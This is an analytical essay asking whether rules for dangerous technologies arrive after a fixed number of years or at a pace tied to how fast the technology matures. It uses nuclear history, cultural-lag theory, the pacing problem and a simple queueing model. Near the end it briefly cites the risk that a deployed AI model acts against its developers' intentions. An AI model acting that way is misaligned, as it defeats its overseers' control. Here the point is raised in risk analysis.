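# Does regulation follow dangerous technologies after a fixed number of years or at the technology's own pace?

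## The two hypotheses and how a governance lag is dated

Governance lag is the time between an event in a technology's history, such as its first public demonstration, and a rule that governs the technology. People have long complained about this lag. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) found that lawyers writing about railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet described a race that the law loses. The complaint, now usually called the "pacing problem", is that law moves slowly while innovation moves fast, so legislators must either regulate without enough facts or do nothing (*Law Proofing the Future*, 2026).

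Rules for a dangerous technology might come late because a legislature or a treaty conference needs a certain number of years whatever the subject. They might also come late because the technology itself spread slowly, and for decades there was too little of it, doing too little damage, for anybody to write a rule about. People who complain that law lags behind technology tend to assume that the speed of one has nothing to do with the speed of the other, but if the second explanation is right, the two are linked.

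Under the fixed-time hypothesis, the lag is about the same number of years however fast a technology matures. Under the technical-pace hypothesis, the lag is a roughly constant share of the time a technology takes to mature, so one that matures twice as fast gets its rules in half the time. Both hypotheses are simplifications, and a real lag may well have one part that stays fixed and another that shrinks when the technology matures faster.

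The difference between the two hypotheses would matter a great deal if *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is right that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Bioweapons, drone swarms and hazards nobody has yet thought of would then arrive several times faster. It is an open question whether the rules for them would also arrive several times faster.

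### Where the count starts

The lag can be measured from demonstration, from some point during commercial spread, or from visible harm. Demonstration is the first public proof that a technology works. Commercial spread is the period from its first sale or first routine use to wide use. Visible harm is the first damage, or published evidence of damage, that people widely attribute to the technology.

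In nuclear power these events lie decades apart. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining, controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The first full-scale commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started its own chain reaction on 2 December 1957, according to Argonne National Laboratory. There had been earlier reactor accidents, but the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 led governments to adopt the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* that September. The convention obliges states to report accidents whose radioactive releases may cross a border. The lag is five months if counted from Chernobyl and almost 44 years if counted from Fermi's chain reaction.

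Even the date of the demonstration is hard to fix. The public knew little of Fermi's experiment until after the war, as EBSCO's *Fermi Creates the First Controlled Nuclear Fission Chain Reaction* notes, so public proof came about three years after the experiment itself. Secret military work will cause the same problem in other cases.

No starting point for measuring the lag is neutral, because of the Collingridge dilemma, which the social theorist David Collingridge described in 1980. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) restates it, governments can still intervene early in a technology's life but cannot foresee its effects, and once the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Counting from demonstration therefore includes years when no government could have known what to regulate, while counting from visible harm leaves out the years when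 the technology became hard to change.

The choice of starting point also affects which hypothesis the same dates support. Suppose that governments act about two years after the first serious accident, and that accidents come sooner when a technology develops faster. The lags will all be about two years if they are counted from the accident, as the fixed-time hypothesis predicts, but they will be shorter for faster-developing technologies if they are counted from demonstration, which fits the technical-pace hypothesis much better.

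### Where the count ends

Dating the arrival of governance is no easier. Voluntary guidelines and codes of conduct often appear before binding rules (statutes, regulations or treaties with legal force) because nobody has to pass a law to issue them. A national rule may come long before a treaty on the same subject, and a treaty itself has several dates.

According to Jankowitsch and Flakus's *International convention on nuclear safety*, the Convention on Nuclear Safety was the first international legal instrument to deal directly with the safety of nuclear power plants. Delegates adopted its text on 17 June 1994. It opened for signature on 20 September 1994 and entered into force on 24 October 1996, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*. It took more than two years to go from adoption to legal force, compared with a month for the 1986 notification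 treaty. Combining the possible start and end dates gives the following lags, in years.

| Count starts at | Notification treaty in force (1986) | Safety treaty open for signature (1994) | Safety treaty in force (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi's pile (1942) | 43.9 | 51.8 | 53.9 |
| Shippingport (1957) | 28.9 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Chernobyl (1986) | 0.5 | 8.4 | 10.5 |

The longest figure is about a hundred times the shortest, and including national law widens the range further. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a federal licence for private reactors three years before Shippingport started up, so the American lag is negative if it is counted from first commercial power.

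Dating a governance lag also requires deciding which rule counts as governing the technology. Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow technical change into four kinds: a new activity may need a special law, the application of existing law to it may be uncertain, existing law may cover too much or too little, and some existing law may become obsolete. The idea of a governance lag fits the first kind best, because a special law has a date. It fits uncertainty badly, because questions such as whether a court should admit a computer print-out as evidence can be answered without a statute.

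A late special law does not prove that no law covered the activity before. *Law Proofing the Future* describes legislators who feel compelled to respond to each new abuse of technology and end up banning practices that general law already prohibited. A lag can also reopen after it has closed, when an existing rule stops working for new technology. The drafters of the US Copyright Act of 1976 tried to write in technology-neutral terms, but home video recorders and digital streaming still produced disputes they had not foreseen.

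Bennett Moses's deeper objection is that law and technology do not each stand at a measurable stage of progress, as the image of a race implies. The objection is fair, and the modest practical response is to measure only the years between one named event and one named rule, rather than how far "law" is behind "technology".

### Maturation time and why it is hard to measure

Testing the technical-pace hypothesis requires knowing how fast each technology developed. Maturation time measures this as the number of years from demonstration to a stated level of capability or use, but that level is hard to choose.

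Researchers usually divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion, a distinction the economist Joseph Schumpeter drew in the 1930s. Grübler, in *Time for a Change* (1996), uses nuclear reactors as an example. Fermi's pile was the invention because it showed that controlled fission was feasible. Shippingport was the innovation, the first use of fission for commercial electricity in the United States, which Grübler dates to 1958, sixteen years after the pile. (Argonne dates the plant's first chain reaction to late 1957.) Diffusion followed, and some forty years later more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, applies the same scheme to AI, with large language models as the invention, an AI code editor as the innovation, and people building simple apps with such tools as an early step in diffusion.

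Each stage has its own speed. Grübler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations in which the step from invention to innovation typically took 15 to 40 years. He measures diffusion as the time a process takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final extent. By that measure, American canals took 31 years to spread. Cars took only 12 to replace horses on American roads, probably because a working horse lasted about that long. Across 265 technical, economic and social changes in the United States, diffusion took anywhere from a few years to two or three centuries.

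Which indicator marks maturity can matter as much as which technology is under study. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, collected rival start and end dates for the early life of sixteen technologies. For nuclear power the start is either 1951, when an experimental reactor ran in Idaho, or 1954, when the Soviet plant at Obninsk began to supply power. The end has more candidates:

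- 1960, when the largest reactors reached a tenth of their eventual maximum size
- 1966, when builders had completed a tenth of the eventual number of units
- 1967, when nuclear power had taken 2.5 per cent of its potential market
- 1973, when total capacity reached a tenth of its eventual level

Bento and Wilson prefer to date nuclear power's maturation from 1954 to 1967, a span of thirteen years, and their longest estimate is 22 years. Other start and end dates give a wider range, from six years (Obninsk in 1954 to the 1960 size threshold) to 31 years (Fermi's pile in 1942 to the 1973 capacity threshold). A governance lag of fifteen years would be more than twice the shortest of these maturation times and about half the longest.

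The dates change again if they are based on cost. American cars reached 2.5 per cent of their potential market in 1911, but their cost fell most steeply in 1924, and the industry did not reach a tenth of its eventual total production until 1937. For stationary steam engines, the dates from different indicators are about 150 years apart. Across all sixteen technologies, the early phase lasted an average of 22 years on the preferred indicators and 75 on those that give the widest span.

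In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found no agreed definition of maturity. Earlier writers had set the threshold for wide use at between 1 and 50 per cent of the market. Gross and colleagues chose 20 per cent of a technology's peak use, though they acknowledged that no figure is the right one. The median time from invention to that level was 32 years across thirteen technologies, ranging from 20 years for LCD televisions to 69 for cars.

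They also point out a bias in their measure that affects any comparison of old and new technologies. A technology still on the rise has not reached its peak, so the researcher has to use today's level instead, and 20 per cent of today's level is a lower threshold that is reached sooner. Recent technologies will therefore seem to have matured faster than they did.

Different indicators may also give conflicting results about whether technology has sped up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports work by the economists Comin and Mestieri on how major technologies spread. The time from a technology's invention to its first arrival in another country has fallen, but the time to wide use within a country may have grown. Anyone testing whether governance lags have shrunk along with maturation times would have to specify which of these maturation times they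 mean.

The type of hazard helps determine which measure to use. Cars do harm roughly in proportion to how many people drive them, so the number of users is a sensible measure. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous could cause its greatest harm with a single user, so capability is the better measure for that kind of technology, perhaps together with cost.

### Two ways for a gap to widen

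"The gap is widening" can mean that a technology spends more years without rules or that it goes through more technical change without rules. People often treat these as the same in conversation, but when technologies speed up, the amount of change without rules can grow even if the number of years doesn't.

In an invented example, a technology takes thirty years to mature after demonstration, and its first binding rule arrives at fifteen years, when development is half done. A later technology of the same kind matures in three years. If the fixed-time hypothesis holds, the rule still takes fifteen years, so it arrives twelve years after the technology has matured. In those fifteen years, five such technologies could mature one after another. If the technical-pace hypothesis holds, the rule arrives after a year and a half, again at the halfway point.

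So neither hypothesis predicts more years without rules. Counting only years would suggest that faster discovery leaves governance no worse off under the fixed-time hypothesis and much better off under the technical-pace hypothesis. The hypotheses differ in the technical gap, the lag as a share of maturation time, which grows tenfold under the fixed-time hypothesis and stays the same under the technical-pace hypothesis. The technical gap is also closer to what a regulator has to deal with, because how powerful, cheap and entrenched a hazard is when the rule arrives depends on how far the technology has developed, and the calendar date is a poor guide to that.

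MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point with two thought experiments. If every historical process accelerated equally, history would take the same course, only faster. If only technology accelerated, the effect would be like slowing down everything else. They compare it to living through the technical change of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. Nobody in that second world waits more calendar years for a rule, but people have a tenth of the waking time to write it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the real acceleration to be uneven in this way, because human thought and institutional schedules are hard to speed up. Their reasoning favors something close to the fixed-time hypothesis, which the historical record may or may not support.

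Calendar time still matters. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical study of optimal regulation, distinguishes what people learn about a technology by scaling it up from what they learn by waiting. Some dangers become apparent only with time, as a slow disease does. If the technology spreads faster, more people are exposed to these dangers before the first evidence appears, however promptly governments then act. The study proposes capping how much a technology may scale up per unit of time and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in, which in effect ties technical change to the calendar.

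Faster discovery would also shorten some stages of maturation more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Invention might then speed up greatly while diffusion hardly changed. If the lag were fixed, the technical gap would stay almost flat when measured against the time to wide use, but would grow several-fold when measured against the time to a dangerous capability.

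## Theoretical arguments for and against a fixed institutional pace

Few writers explicitly defend the fixed-time hypothesis. Its support comes mostly from broader theories of why laws and customs change slowly. The oldest of these still in use is cultural lag, which the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed in 1922.

### Cultural lag

Ogburn separated material culture (houses, factories, machines) from "adaptive culture" (the customs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to material things). Each invention adds to the stock of things that later inventors can combine, so material culture grows at an increasing rate. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* describes this growth as exponential in its summary of the theory. Ogburn thought that most modern social change starts with material inventions and that adaptive culture follows after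 a delay. He concluded that ill-adjusted laws and customs would accumulate, perhaps until people discarded them all at once in a revolution.

This conclusion depends on delays staying long when inventions come faster, a premise Ogburn did not defend. The number of inventions a society is still adjusting to equals the number of inventions a year multiplied by the average delay. With one invention a year and a delay of 25 years, that number is 25. If the rate of invention doubles and the delay stays the same, it rises to 50, but if the delay also halves, it remains 25. It grows only if the delay shrinks by a smaller factor than the rate of invention rises, which is disputed.

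Ogburn worked through only one case in detail, that of workmen's compensation laws, which let injured workers receive payment without having to sue. Before these laws, an American employer could usually defeat a claim by showing that the worker had accepted the risks of the job or been careless, or that a colleague had caused the accident. By 1870 about 3.5 million American men worked in industry, transport and trade. Applying the accident rate of the 1910s, Ogburn estimated that 3,500 of them died at work that year. He judged that the country began to need compensation laws between 1850 and 1870, and he put the lag before they arrived at about half a century. No state had one in force before 1910, but 22 did by 1915 and 42 by the start of 1922.

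Some of the causes of delay that Ogburn listed would hold up a law however fast the technology spread, such as most state legislatures meeting only every two years. Other causes depend on how far the technology has spread. Legislators answered to the whole population while only some workers ran the risk, and Ogburn thought that a society made up entirely of such workers would have acted sooner. If factories had spread twice as fast, the legislatures would still have met every two years, but industrial workers would have become a large share of the voters earlier. So his list suggests that one part of the lag is fixed and another part shrinks when the technology spreads faster.

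Neither hypothesis easily explains the timing of laws in different countries. Germany had a workers' compensation scheme in 1884, so the idea was already available to American lawmakers. Britain, which had industrialised first, followed only in the 1890s. Countries with similar machines and a known remedy acted decades apart, probably for political reasons.

Ogburn's starting date is also a judgement about when Americans ought to have acted, since industry had grown without any sharp break. Critics have made this kind of objection for a century. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, faults the theory's causal explanation, its measurement and its choice of cases. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* suggests that the theory survived because it let social scientists take sides on social questions while appearing to measure something objective. The half-century fairly describes one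 slow reform, but it is weak evidence for how long institutions need in general.

### The pacing problem and the law of disruption

The modern version of the argument adds that institutions are getting slower. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, set it out in 2011. His first premise is that science and technology are accelerating. The cost of reading DNA had fallen 100,000-fold in a decade, and scientific citations on nanotechnology had been doubling every 2.4 years.

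Marchant's second premise is that legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down. A legislature can take up only a few issues each session, and it often prioritizes one only after a crisis. Agencies have to produce increasing amounts of analysis to satisfy Congress and survive court challenges, a trend that legal scholars call ossification. Courts follow precedent and take years to decide a single case. When a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged antitrust violations in 2001, the conduct was six years old, which the judges said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Marchant concluded that the gap will widen unless somebody slows science or makes legal institutions more adaptable, and he thought only the second option was realistic.

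If both premises hold, governance lags are getting longer in years, which is worse than the fixed-time hypothesis predicts. But ossification, if it is real (the statistics on rulemaking are disputed), comes mostly from accumulating procedure. It would have slowed agencies even if technology had stood still, so it is weak evidence of how the lag changes when a technology matures faster. Marchant offers one direct link between technology and slower rulemaking, arguing that more complex technologies draw more interested parties into a proceeding, which lengthens it.

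The evidence for acceleration is also less relevant than it looks, because technical growth does not always create new legal problems. Marchant reports that the GenBank database grew from 606 DNA sequences in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009, but not every added sequence created a new problem for lawmakers. Bennett Moses gives the electric can opener as an example of a new technology that required no change in the law.

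Marchant's point about crises even counts against a fixed pace, since disasters will tend to come sooner when a technology spreads sooner.

Several of his examples concern old rules that nobody updated. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals may cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of possible carcinogens. Congress did not amend the ban until 1996. A delay like that has little to do with how fast the technology spread, and no visible disaster pushed legislators to end it. A fixed or even lengthening delay may therefore be more plausible for revising rules than for writing the first ones.

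In 2009 the writer Larry Downes stated the contrast as a "law of disruption". Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, quotes it as "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes mostly welcomed this difference, but others cite the law as a warning.

The law of disruption is similar to the fixed-time hypothesis but not quite the same. Suppose that a technology's capability doubles every two years and that the rules always suit the technology of four years earlier. The rules then fit a quarter of current capability. If capability is 100 units today, the shortfall is 75, and two years later it is 150. The gap in capability widens even though the lag stays at four years. If the capability that the rules fit instead rose by a fixed amount each year, the lag in years would eventually grow without limit, because exponential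 growth always overtakes linear growth. Nobody can check which of these is happening, because nobody has proposed a unit for measuring the progress of law.

Both arguments also rest on the assumption that institutions gain little from the technologies around them. Technology Liberation Front cites the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that modern transport and communications made the growth of big government in the twentieth century much easier. If officials can use new tools to gather evidence or draft rules, their pace may rise along with everyone else's, but these tools would not shorten statutory consultation periods.

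### Rules need an object

The case for the technical-pace hypothesis is that legislators, regulators and judges mostly act once a technology has uses, users and disputes. These appear sooner when the technology spreads sooner, so the rules should come sooner too.

Railways illustrate the first step. Bennett Moses remarks that nobody would suggest a law for vehicles on fixed tracks was necessary before such vehicles were possible. By 1858 lawyers had two American treatises on railway law, covering rights over the track and harm to passengers, employees, livestock and land. Genetic testing also led to litigation, including cases about whether a doctor must warn a patient's relatives that they may carry the same disease.

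Courts have a particular reason to wait because, according to *Law Proofing the Future*, they decide actual disputes on known facts, between parties who each have an interest in persuading the judge. Regulators also seem to wait. Kaal, in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity*, blames the pacing problem on much the same causes as Marchant does, but adds that governments mostly regulate after problems have arisen. He wants them to watch where investors put their money so that they notice a technology before it reaches the market. Even that signal would presumably arrive earlier for a technology that developed faster.

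The speed at which a technology spreads matters more for some technologies than for others. Bennett Moses distinguishes technologies that raise legal problems as soon as they exist from those that raise them only through their accumulated social and economic effects. In vitro fertilisation belongs to the first group because it created something new, a human embryo outside the body. The first such embryo raised the question of its legal status, so lawmakers could start work at about the same time whether later adoption was slow or rapid. A technique that makes manufacturing slightly cheaper belongs to the second group, because its legal effects depend almost entirely on how widely it spreads.

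A larger weakness is that the argument explains only when lawmaking begins. After the first disputes, somebody still has to collect evidence, draft a text, consult on it and get it through a vote. More users and accidents may shorten those steps by raising political pressure, but a legislature already in a hurry cannot save much more time.

Legislators can take up one fast technology before slower ones because it produces users and accidents first. If every technology develops twice as fast, twice as many urgent problems compete for the same legislative session, and legislators cannot put them all first. The argument that regulation follows a technology's own pace is therefore more convincing for a single fast technology than for the general acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from AI.

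### What Collingridge's dilemma is about

Collingridge's dilemma, which people often cite as further support for a fixed institutional pace, is different from the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front conflates the two, calling the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with more stress on social causes and an implied preference for early control.

The dilemma arises because a government knows too little about a technology early on, and the technology is hard to change once it is entrenched. Neither problem depends on how long a legislature takes to pass a law. Even a government that could legislate overnight would not know what to prohibit in the early years and would struggle to change the technology later. If a government could foresee every harm, it would avoid the dilemma even if each statute took ten years, because it could start ten years early.

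The dilemma describes a period in which regulation is most useful, after the harms become clear and before the technology is entrenched. Suppose, using invented figures, that a technology's harms become clear eight years after it is demonstrated and it becomes entrenched after fourteen, leaving six years to regulate it. For a technology that matures twice as fast, the dates might be four and seven years, leaving three. A government that needs four years to turn clear evidence into a rule would regulate the slower technology in time but not the faster one.

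That failure comes from combining the dilemma with a fixed institutional delay. If the government took two years instead of four, it would succeed both times. The period between evidence and entrenchment may also vanish. If the harms take time to appear, the evidence could still arrive in year eight while entrenchment moved up to year seven. Then even a legislature that acted instantly would be too late to control the technology easily.

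### Waiting on purpose

A government may also be slow because waiting is the better policy. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company with a real option can make an investment now or later, or not at all, and this flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain. Regulators can likewise act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more. A new rule should therefore bring enough benefit to make up for the flexibility lost by adopting it. On this view, it is often best to wait for a while even when the gap between technology and regulation is widening.

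*Towards an efficiency interpretation of regulatory implementation lags* (1996) reaches a related conclusion using an economic model of pollution standards. In the model, an agency must tighten its standards as control techniques improve but can choose when. Longer delays encourage the regulated industry to do more research of its own and discourage outside developers. This is probably because a firm gains less from a cleaner process if discovering it immediately brings a stricter standard, while an outside developer has few customers until a new standard forces firms to buy. Some delay may therefore leave society better off, and slow regulation does not prove that an agency is incompetent or controlled by industry.

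If some lags are deliberate, long lags alone don't show that institutions can't move faster. Deliberate lags should also depend on how fast the technology spreads. A regulator who waits for evidence gains some information from each use of the technology and accepts some harm. When the technology spreads twice as fast, the information and the harm both accumulate twice as fast, so the sensible time to wait falls by about half. Rational delay therefore fits the technical-pace hypothesis better than the fixed-time one, except where the information takes years to emerge however fast the technology spreads.

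The real-option argument is incomplete because the option to act later can lose its value. Entrenchment makes later action harder, and some harms are irreversible, so a regulator who waits also gives up choices. Rinehart replies that regulators already have plenty of tools, and he counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI. For dangers to human survival, he prioritizes detection over prevention. That seems sound only if detection leaves enough time to respond, which it might not with a fast-spreading pathogen.

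### Objections to the idea of a race

All the arguments so far share the assumption that a technology arrives before the rules for it. The University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* page describes this account, in which facts and artefacts precede norms, as widely accepted. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science, technology and law, rejects this account.

Jasanoff (2007), in *Making Order*, treats "law lag" as one of several stories that lawyers and their critics tell about law and science. The others describe a clash of cultures, a crisis, or the deference of one institution to the other. She contrasts them with co-production, the view that law and science shape each other. She objects in particular to casting science and technology as active and law as reactive, because that makes technical change look almost predetermined. In *Law, Science, and Technology* she points out that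 law shapes ideas of invention, ownership and acceptable risk, as well as the conditions for discovery. Governments also help technologies spread. Bennett Moses notes that they have subsidised railways and high-performance computing and have required health insurers to cover in vitro fertilisation.

Co-production makes the number of years between an event and a statute harder to interpret, because the law may have influenced the technology's maturation time as well as the lag. If one government regulates early and strictly, the technology may spread slowly there, which gives a short lag and a long maturation time. If another government waits, the technology may spread quickly, which gives a longer lag and a shorter maturation time. A researcher comparing the two would find that rules came later where the technology spread faster, even if its speed had no effect on either legislature.

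Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that science and technology, in turn, "govern lives as surely as law does", by making some ways of living seem natural and others deficient. A conflict over a new technology may therefore end without a statute. Engineers may build public concerns into the design, as Bennett Moses observes, or people's ethics may change until the conflict fades. The absence of a special law in these cases does not show that lawmakers are behind.

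Her account of the legal problems that technology creates also raises a difficulty for the phrase "institutional pace". Courts can settle how an existing rule applies to a new practice, specialist agencies can regulate a new field, and law reform bodies can look for obsolete rules. These institutions work at different speeds, so an argument for a fixed delay must specify which institution it refers to, and the relevant institution may change from one technology to the next.

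*Law Proofing the Future* argues that most new technologies don't need their own rules. Much of the general law that already applies to them consists of standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care, and judges decide what those standards require in each case. With detailed rules, lawmakers must decide the requirements in advance, which is expensive, and the rules work poorly when the technology changes.

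The article's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. Once such computers were common in offices, an employee who broke company policy by checking personal email was arguably also breaking federal law. The Supreme Court did not narrow the law until 2021. A table of governance lags would count the 1986 law as an early success, although courts and lawyers then spent decades arguing over what it covered.

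The article describes legislators as too quick to panic and the lawmaking process as too slow to keep up. These claims are in some tension, but both can be true if fear leads legislators to pass the first statute quickly and nothing comparable leads them to revise it. First rules and revisions would then again follow different timescales.

The case for relying on general law is good where victims can trace their injury to somebody who can pay for it. It is much weaker for a technology that could let one person kill thousands. Murder is already illegal, but a trial after the killings does little for anyone, and the useful rules are those that restrict access to the technology beforehand.

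### What each position predicts

Suppose one technology takes twenty years to mature and gets its first binding rule after ten, so its technical gap is 0.5. A similar technology then matures in ten years. The figures below follow from each position if nothing else changes.

| Position | Predicted lag for the faster technology | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions keep a fixed pace, as Ogburn's pile-up requires | 10 years | 1.0 |
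| Institutions are also slowing, as Marchant holds | More than 10 years | Above 1.0 |
| Lawmakers act once uses and disputes exist, and the whole lag scales | 5 years | 0.5 |
| Disputes took 6 of the 10 years to appear, and procedure took a fixed 4 | 7 years | 0.7 |
| Regulators wait for information that comes from use | About 5 years | About 0.5 |
| Regulators wait for information that comes only with time | About 10 years | About 1.0 |

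If legal change really is linear, Downes's law makes the same prediction for the faster technology as Marchant's argument. Collingridge's dilemma predicts that the useful period for regulation will be about half as long for the faster technology as for the slower one, or shorter still if the harms are slow to appear, but it does not give a figure for the lag.

Jasanoff's view gives no general figure either, because the timing of regulation would depend on why the second technology matured faster. If a government had sped it up with subsidies, officials would already be involved and might write conditions into the funding long before any accident. If the government had instead removed legal restrictions, officials might be reluctant to bring them back. *Law Proofing the Future* implies that general law would cover both technologies from their first day, and that neither would usually need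 a special statute.

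## A simple model of what faster discovery does to the gap

A simple formula shows that the effect of faster discovery on the gap depends heavily on how much of the governance lag is fixed and how much shrinks when a technology matures faster. The numbers are invented, and the formula doesn't come from any published study.

Call the maturation time T, and let c be the share of it that passes before regulators can act, because until then there are too few users, accidents or disputes. Let F be the fixed years, the time that passes however fast the technology develops. The governance lag is then

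L = F + cT

and the technical gap is

G = L/T = F/T + c

If technologies mature k times faster, maturation time falls to T/k. The lag becomes F + cT/k, which gets closer to F as k rises but never goes below it. The technical gap becomes kF/T + c, which grows without limit as k rises unless F is zero.

### A fivefold speed-up

Suppose a technology takes 20 years to mature, and regulators can act once half of that time has passed but then need six years to make a binding rule. The rule arrives in year 16, when the technology is four-fifths of the way to maturity, so the technical gap is 0.8.

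Now suppose that technologies mature five times faster, in four years. Regulators can start after two years but still need six more, so the rule arrives in year 8. The lag has halved, but the rule now arrives four years after the technology matures. The technical gap is now 2.0, which is 2.5 times as large as before.

If the same 16-year lag had been wholly fixed (F = 16, c = 0), it would stay at 16 years after the speed-up, and the gap would rise fivefold to 4.0. If it had been wholly proportional (F = 0, c = 0.8), it would fall to 3.2 years, and the gap would stay at 0.8.

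If discovery speeds up by a factor of k and a fraction s of the old lag was fixed, the gap grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)s. In the mixed example, s is 6/16, or 0.375, so a fivefold speed-up makes the gap 2.5 times as large. If only a tenth of the lag had been fixed, the same speed-up would have widened the gap by 40 per cent. Even a small fixed part matters when k is large, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in under a decade implies a k above ten.

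F includes every delay that takes calendar time, whether or not an institution causes it, such as the wait for a slow disease to appear.

F might also shrink for reasons unrelated to the regulated technology. If officials used AI to work j times faster, the gap would be (k/j)F/T + c. If technologies matured five times faster and officials worked twice as fast, the gap in the example would be 1.25 instead of 2.0. It would stay at 0.8 only if officials sped up as much as technology did.

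### Using an elasticity instead

Economists would more often describe this relationship with a lag elasticity, the percentage change in the lag for a one per cent change in maturation time. Researchers could estimate this elasticity by comparing many past technologies. If it is a constant e, a k-fold speed-up divides the lag by k to the power e and multiplies the technical gap by k to the power (1 − e). With a fivefold speed-up, the gap grows fivefold if e is 0, about 2.2-fold if e is 0.5, and not at all if e is 1.

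The two versions give different results for large speed-ups. With a constant elasticity above zero, the lag can shrink towards zero, but in the linear formula it can't fall below F. The elasticity in the linear formula equals the proportional part of the lag divided by the whole lag, so it changes as discovery speeds up. In the mixed example, the speed-up reduces it from 10/16, or about 0.63, to 2/8, or 0.25.

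Suppose a researcher measured an elasticity of 0.63 from slow technologies and used it to forecast the effects of a fivefold speed-up. The researcher would predict a lag of 5.9 years and a gap 1.8 times as large, but the correct answers are 8 years and 2.5 times. If part of the lag is fixed, forecasts that use an elasticity from the historical record will understate how much a large speed-up widens the gap.

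### How many hazards are ungoverned at once

Faster discovery would probably also bring new hazards more often. Little's law, a theorem about queues, gives the average number waiting for a rule. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* uses the example of a supermarket, where the average number of customers inside equals the number who arrive per hour multiplied by the average hours each one stays. Likewise, the average number of ungoverned hazards equals the number that arrive per year multiplied by the average lag in years. The same product underlies Ogburn's pile-up of ill-adjusted laws. The law holds whether hazards arrive evenly or in bursts, and whatever order legislators deal with them in, as long as rules keep pace with arrivals in the long run.

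If a new hazard appears every two years and regulation follows 16 years later, eight hazards are ungoverned at any one time. If discovery becomes five times faster, five new hazards appear every two years.

| | Lag | Technical gap | Ungoverned hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 16 years | 0.8 | 8 |
| After, wholly fixed lag | 16 years | 4.0 | 40 |
| After, mixed lag | 8 years | 2.0 | 20 |
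| After, wholly proportional lag | 3.2 years | 0.8 | 8 |

The last two columns grow by the same factor only because arrivals and maturation speed up equally in this model. If AI made each technology mature faster without adding new ones, the count in the mixed case would fall to four.

The higher counts also take time to build up. With a wholly fixed lag, 2.5 hazards arrive each year after the speed-up, but legislators are still writing rules for hazards from 16 years earlier, when one arrived every two years. The number of hazards without rules therefore grows by two a year and takes 16 years to reach 40. If the acceleration lasted only a decade, the number would reach 28, and none of the hazards that arrived during that decade would have a rule by the end of it.

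### When legislators run out of time

So far F has been assumed to be the same number of years however many hazards there are. But legislators can handle only a few subjects per session, as Marchant pointed out, so part of F is the delay before they take up a hazard, and that delay depends on how many other hazards also need their attention.

Suppose the six fixed years consist of four for gathering evidence, consulting and drafting, and two for getting through the legislature. In the standard model of a queue with one server and random arrivals, the average time to get through is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both in hazards per year. If the legislature can deal with one hazard a year and one arrives every two years, each takes two years on average to get through. If arrivals rise to 0.9 a year, the average rises to ten years, even though the legislature can still deal with more hazards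 than arrive.

At 2.5 arrivals a year the queue keeps growing, because 1.5 more hazards join it each year than leave it. After ten years about 16 hazards would be waiting, and a new one would take about 17 years to get through it. Adding four years of preparation and two years before regulators can act gives a total lag of about 23 years, up from 16 before the speed-up. So faster discovery can lengthen the lag in calendar years, which neither the fixed-time nor the technical-pace hypothesis predicts.

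The legislature could prevent this by dealing with three hazards a year, which would keep the average wait at two years and take less than five times its old capacity. It could reach that rate by passing one statute for a whole class of technologies or by delegating work to specialist agencies. Legislators would presumably also deal with the worst hazards first, so the average wait may be a poor guide to how long those hazards go unregulated. Working in that order helps only if legislators can identify the worst hazards early.

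### When a wider gap is more dangerous

Whether a technical gap of 2.0 is more dangerous than one of 0.8 depends on how the risk arises. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

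In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the distinction to AI. An AI model already in use carries a state risk, since every month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, carries a step risk. Slowing development adds months of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. A complete pause prevents the step risk for as long as the pause lasts, but the state risk continues.

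Suppose that every ungoverned technology carries the same small state risk each year. The risk in any one year then rises in proportion to the number of ungoverned hazards, which is five times as high if the lag is wholly fixed. The fifty hazards that would have taken a century to arrive now arrive in twenty years. With a fixed lag, each still spends 16 years without a rule, so the total risk from all fifty is the same as before. In the mixed case, the total halves. The total state risk therefore depends on the lag in years, and a wider technical gap does not by itself raise it.

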